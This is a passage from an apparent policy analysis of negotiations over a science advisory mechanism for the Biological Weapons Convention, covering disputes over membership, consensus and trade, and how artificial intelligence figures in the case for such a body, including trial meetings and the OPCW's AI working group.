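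The United States opposed all of this language. When the chair asked whether it could join the consensus, its delegate replied, "regrettably, we cannot", and gave no reason in that exchange. It had taken the same position in February. CBW Events recorded that it was the only delegation not to join a consensus on the wording.

The 2022 conference makes the American position harder to defend as a matter of BWC practice. The United States joined decisions there that reaffirmed "equitable geographical representation" as a principle and called for balanced involvement of men and women among the ISU's staff.

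Pakistan offered new wording on 21 August, but Spain said it diluted the reference to gender and that "gender balance" was already a concession. Uganda argued for geographic balance on practical grounds. Its delegate said the country had frequent disease outbreaks and that it would be shocking for experts to discuss them without people from affected places. Panama added that Latin America, Africa and Europe were vulnerable in different ways. On this view, geographic balance would improve the advice as well as make the membership fairer. Pakistan kept its wording in the draft as a basis for more talks, according to the United Nations transcript.

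Even with agreement on the principle, states would still have to divide the seats. The BWC has traditionally had three regional groups, inherited from the Cold War, but in 2022 Russia left the Eastern European Group and formed its own. States would have to decide whether a one-member group should have a reserved seat on a committee of up to 25.

### Consensus and the annual meeting

States disagree over the words "by consensus", which recur in brackets throughout the draft. In February several delegations objected to a sentence under which the Review Conference would choose the mechanism's broad themes "by consensus", saying the Working Group shouldn't tell a Review Conference how to operate. Others wanted to keep the phrase and argued that consensus was the basis of multilateral diplomacy. On 18 August states accepted a paragraph on renewing the mechanism's mandate except for those words,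 and on 21 August they accepted two more paragraphs with the same exception.

States already take BWC decisions by consensus in practice, so the phrase might change little at first. It would mainly add the practice to the mechanism's own rules. Critics worry that this would give any single government a lasting veto over the mechanism's work.

Russia connected this dispute to other parts of the text. On 18 August it held back several paragraphs, including one on appointing the mechanism's chair every year, until states settled another paragraph it considered linked. On 21 August it asked for brackets around a whole paragraph because both of its sentences depended on the principle of consensus. When Germany asked for brackets around "by consensus", Russia went back to the chair's original text, and the new wording was dropped for the time being.

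States also disagree about the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties. In 2022 they made it responsible for managing the work between Review Conferences, including budgets and organisation. Some now want it to oversee the mechanisms and decide how they operate, but Russia, Cuba and Iran have resisted giving it a role. In 2025 CBW Events recorded an argument from the debate that the same states attend the annual meeting and the Review Conference, often in the same room, and should be as capable of taking decisions at one as at the other.

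With every decision left to the Review Conference, the mechanism might have no Reporting Committee for five years if the conference failed to agree on the members. The annual meeting could step in, as it did in 2017, but it isn't a dependable backup because it also needs consensus and was unable to hold substantive discussions in 2023 or 2024.

States got around the problem for one small task, replacing committee members who leave early. According to the United Nations transcript, on 21 August Russia accepted the paragraph on informal talks about replacements on condition that it didn't mention the Meeting of States Parties, the formal annual meeting. States could therefore choose a replacement in a video call, but the text gives the annual meeting no role in the choice.

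The United States had assumed that replacements would come from the Review Group, but in the same exchange Russia said that governments could also propose outside experts. The United States accepted the paragraph but said it would need to look again at the rules for the list of replacements.

### The tie to the cooperation mechanism

Even if states agree on the full text for a science mechanism, they might not adopt it without a second mechanism for cooperation under Article X. That article gives states a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and many developing countries regard this as part of the bargain in which they gave up biological weapons. CBW Events wrote in 2025 that states were unlikely to adopt either mechanism without the other. Delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms match.

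Money is one obstacle. In August the United States objected to letting the cooperation mechanism's trust fund accept contributions from donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union. Everyone else who spoke on 18 August favoured a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands had warned the day before that it probably wouldn't contribute if the EU couldn't. Canada and South Africa, which led the talks on the fund, reported at the end of the week that there was no consensus.

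Export controls and sanctions are even harder to agree on. Some importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help someone make a weapon. On 21 August states agreed on a paragraph recalling what earlier Review Conferences had said about restrictions on transfers. They then disagreed over whether national export rules should be consistent with "the Convention" or with the Convention "including inter alia Article X".

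Iran, Cuba, China and Belarus supported the longer version because the passage was about cooperation. The United States, France, Germany and Japan preferred the shorter one because singling out Article X might weaken the treaty's other obligations. The United States offered to accept the reference if the text also mentioned Article III, which bans helping anyone to acquire biological weapons. Iran responded by proposing a paragraph against using Article III to restrict peaceful trade, and the chair sent the issue back to a small group. The dispute could determine whether scientists get to advise governments, although it doesn't concern how they would do so.

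Some individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better. CBW Events suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of the BWC's Article X, so states wouldn't have to balance two mechanisms. The protocol could cover science advice for investigations of alleged attacks. But it doesn't ban developing or stockpiling the weapons, so a science body under it would probably have a narrower role than the one states have been negotiating under the BWC.

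## How does artificial intelligence enter the case for a science body?

Artificial intelligence (AI) comes up in the BWC debate as a reason to act quickly, as a subject on which states need advice, and as a tool for carrying out the treaty. The need for advice is the best argument for a standing body. But under the draft rules, a question that arose in April could take 20 months to answer, and AI can change a lot in that time.

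### A reason to hurry

The Working Group's chair opened the August 2026 session by citing recent reports that AI had helped design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that a gap could open between what the technology can do and states' ability to understand and govern it. According to CBW Events, he said that closing that gap "is precisely why our work here matters".

Guterres made a similar argument in his message of 7 December, saying that AI and other innovations were making the destructive power of biology easier to obtain and faster to use, and that "technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He urged delegates to agree on their report that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and resources. The Brussels Times reported that he also pointed out the treaty's lack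 of any way to verify compliance, and a science body would not change that.

States have also heard from the companies and laboratories that build the systems. On 20 August, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security spoke at a 45-minute side event organised by the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. According to the event description in the programme published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the most advanced AI was beginning to make it easier to plan the misuse of biology and was reducing the need for some of the practical know-how that people normally gain in a laboratory. The speakers were also to explain what the evidence did not yet support.

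That briefing is an argument for an independent body. Developers know their own systems best, but they have an interest in how governments see them, and a small delegation has few ways to check what it hears. A committee of scientists could compare the developers' accounts with one another and with outside tests, although it would still depend on the developers for much of the evidence.

Urgency alone is a weaker argument for a science body. Governments were proposing science reviews decades before anyone worried about AI-designed viruses, and the disputes that have held up the text are about consensus, money and trade, which a stronger warning about AI doesn't settle. The chair adjourned the meeting early on the day he gave his own warning, and said he was "really disappointed".

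### Trying out the hybrid model on AI

The best evidence on how the proposed body might handle AI comes from a trial run. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, organised it with the US National Academies. They had planned one meeting but decided they needed two to imitate both halves of the hybrid model, according to the Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024).

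An online meeting on 14 November 2023 stood in for the open body. The organisers ran the same agenda twice that day so that people in different time zones could attend. They had chosen a broad topic, AI and the life sciences, for this meeting to narrow down. In February 2024 a smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, to act as the expert committee. InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports 38 participants from 32 countries, with 20 observers invited to follow online.

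The organisers found experts through national academies, BWC governments and other contacts. They put scientific credentials ahead of nationality but sought a balance of regions, genders and career stages. They used the UN's five regional groups instead of the BWC's traditional three. In Trieste they gave out personal name tags to stress that participants were not representing states.

The Trieste meeting began with three briefings and a general discussion. Participants then split into two groups, which both discussed how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it could help or harm security. A science adviser drafted the report overnight, and the participants edited it and accepted a preliminary version before they left. The organisers thought this process would take an established board about a month.

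A varied group of scientists was able to agree very quickly on a factual account of a difficult subject. They also suggested practical steps, including an introductory guide to AI for governments and a temporary working group on selected risks and benefits. They singled out AI-enabled protein design as immediately relevant to the treaty.

The attempt to narrow the topic was less successful. The Trieste groups raised many of the same points as the open online meeting three months earlier. The InterAcademy Partnership took this as a sign of how broad and complex the subject is, but it also suggests that the earlier meeting hadn't narrowed the topic enough. The real Review Group could have the same trouble if it spends its four days listing everything that might matter and leaves the committee to start again.

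The speed also had drawbacks. The participants didn't try to write recommendations, which experts from rival countries would probably find hardest to agree on. Their report has one passage on how AI could bridge gaps between richer and poorer countries and another on how it could deepen them. According to a note, the first discussion had left out the cost of running the tools. With a month to work on the text, the participants might have reconciled the two passages.

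The organisers concluded that the hybrid was feasible and that each half added something of its own. The trial did not provide enough evidence for that conclusion, because both meetings were by invitation, so no government had a right to send anyone, and the organisers were judging their own exercise. Peter McGrath, who chaired the Trieste meeting, was more cautious. Summing up a later event in Geneva, he said the concept needed more refinement before and even during implementation, according to the InterAcademy Partnership.

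Some of the technical findings are already out of date. In February 2024 the participants listed several limits of biological design tools, including that protein design did not scale up to anything as complex as a virus. They expected some of the limits to ease, and thirty months later the Working Group's chair was citing AI-designed viruses. It is still true, as the participants also pointed out, that turning an AI-produced design into a biological agent takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. A science body that studied AI only once would soon be giving states out-of-date advice.

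### The chemical board's work on AI

In 2018 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board included a section on AI in its report to the CWC Review Conference, and in June 2022 it held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry. In 2023 it recommended that the OPCW monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely. In July 2024 the Director-General announced a temporary working group on AI, whose one-year mandate began on 1 January 2025, according to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

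*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) describes a group of three board members and 12 outside experts. The 15 members came from 14 countries, including the United States and China, and from universities, military institutions and companies such as Google DeepMind. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted one of the three full meetings. Between meetings, the members met online every two weeks for most of the year.

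The members had a much narrower brief than the scientists in Trieste. Their terms of reference listed six technical areas, from software that plans how to make a chemical to simulations for training inspectors. They also had to identify which warning signs could reveal misuse and which AI applications were mature enough for the OPCW to use. They divided the six areas among four subgroups according to members' expertise.

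The group's report came out in March 2026 with 16 recommendations. The members found that AI was already speeding up the search for ways to make chemicals and the prediction of their toxicity. Misuse of the same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a harmful chemical. Automated laboratories that people can operate remotely might also remove some of the traditional signs of a weapons programme. The group therefore wanted the OPCW to list indicators of AI misuse and to contact the companies that sell synthesis-planning software, especially those that don't check who their users are.

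Almost all the recommendations are tasks for the OPCW or its staff. Only the last, on pairing countries advanced in AI with others that are not, is also addressed to states. A BWC working group could copy the method, but it would have to address most of its advice to governments, because the ISU is too small to carry out such a programme.

The group also concluded that no single, time-limited assessment of AI could remain sufficient. It suggested regular reviews by OPCW staff, expert meetings, small focus groups of board members, or some combination of these. The conclusion is good support for a permanent BWC body because the group had just spent a year on a one-off study.

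### A tool for carrying out the treaty

Some governments are more interested in what AI could do for the BWC. The United States and Germany held a side event on 19 August 2026 about using AI to modernise how states carry out the treaty. Its description in UNODA's programme separated practical near-term uses from those that would first need more mature models and better data.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) examined AI together with distributed ledgers, which are shared digital records that are hard to alter unnoticed. It expects these tools to improve record-keeping, administration and confidence that research is peaceful, provided states deal with data quality, human oversight, compatibility between systems and unequal access. SIPRI also reports that the United States encouraged countries at the UN General Assembly in 2025 to join a US-led AI verification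 initiative.

VERIBIO, a project in Hamburg, shows what AI-assisted verification might involve. Its researchers are using an AI model to learn the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. A deviation could mean that someone has swapped the strain for one that produces a harmful agent. They aim to detect such a swap without exposing the company's confidential methods. UNIDIR (2026) describes the research as early-stage.

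The Trieste participants suggested a more modest use of AI. It could summarise the information that states already exchange about their biological activities as a confidence-building measure, if governments agreed to put that information in a shared digital space. The participants also thought that more ambitious systems might spot a suspicious pattern but probably couldn't establish what anyone intended.

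Countries can build these tools without a science body, but scientists from many countries could test how accurate the tools are before anyone relies on them. A government accused on the basis of an AI system's output would want to know how often the system is wrong, and would be unlikely to trust the country that built it to say. The OPCW's working group wanted independent checks of this kind for AI that identifies chemicals, and planned to involve the laboratories that the organisation has designated for chemical analysis. Similar work under the BWC could draw the committee into the dispute over verification, so some governments might try to keep it off the agenda.

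### Could the body keep pace?

How artificial intelligence enters the case depends largely on how a question reaches the scientists. The examples below follow the October 2025 text from the BWC Working Group, in which the annual meeting, usually held in December, assigns specific topics. They assume that negotiators keep this arrangement and that the scientists report to states each December.

| How the question reaches the scientists | Example | Time until a report |
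|---|---|---|
| The annual meeting assigns it as soon as it arises | December 2028 to December 2029 | 12 months |
| It arises in April and waits for the next annual meeting | April 2028 to December 2029 | 20 months |
| Committee members put it on their own agenda in April | April 2028 to December 2028 | 8 months |
| States leave it to the next Review Conference | April 2028 to 2032 | About four years, plus any study the conference asks for |

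The eight-month route would work only if the committee had a meeting left that year and was free to report on a topic nobody had assigned. For a subject like AI, the rule that lets members add agenda items may be the most useful one in the draft.

The OPCW's Director-General can ask for advice between sessions. On 22 and 23 April 2024 he brought together ten outside experts on AI, two of them board members. The OPCW published an account of the meeting a month later.

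In-depth work is slow at the OPCW too. The AI working group's report appeared 20 months after the Director-General announced the group, the same length of time as in the BWC example that starts in April. But governments could learn from the group's work before the final report. OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board Documents* lists a summary of each of the group's three meetings, all dated 2025.

Temporary working groups would let the BWC study a question in more depth, but probably not more quickly. The OPCW took almost six months to start a group after announcing it, and a BWC group would face more hurdles. A group would therefore be a poor way to find out what this year's AI models can do, but it could still be worthwhile for a question that will matter in three years, such as which signs of misuse national authorities should look for.

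Short briefs could be much faster, and states already receive some. UNIDIR and the ISU run an online *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention*. On 26 November 2025, UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) covered AI design tools. Ten weeks later, UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) covered general-purpose systems.

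These sessions weaken the claim that diplomats can't get timely information without a new body. But they don't provide findings from experts whom all states have accepted, so a government can easily dismiss a speaker it dislikes. A two-page brief from the Reporting Committee would be harder to dismiss. According to UNIDIR, speakers at an August event on the mechanism's design also favoured short, accessible briefs, drawing on the experience of the UN Secretary-General's scientific board. They added that recording dissent openly is often more useful than pressing for agreement. It would also save time.

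The committee could build on existing work. The research organisation RAND, for example, already grades the risk of AI-enabled biological tools to flag dangerous capabilities early. The overnight draft in Trieste suggests that 25 experts could agree on a factual update within weeks if they saved recommendations for the annual report.

It would probably be best to let the committee issue such updates on its own initiative and use working groups for slower questions. States may not allow this, since in August some of them strongly resisted even annual reports. If every brief had to wait for the Review Group's yearly meeting, it would arrive no sooner than the annual report.
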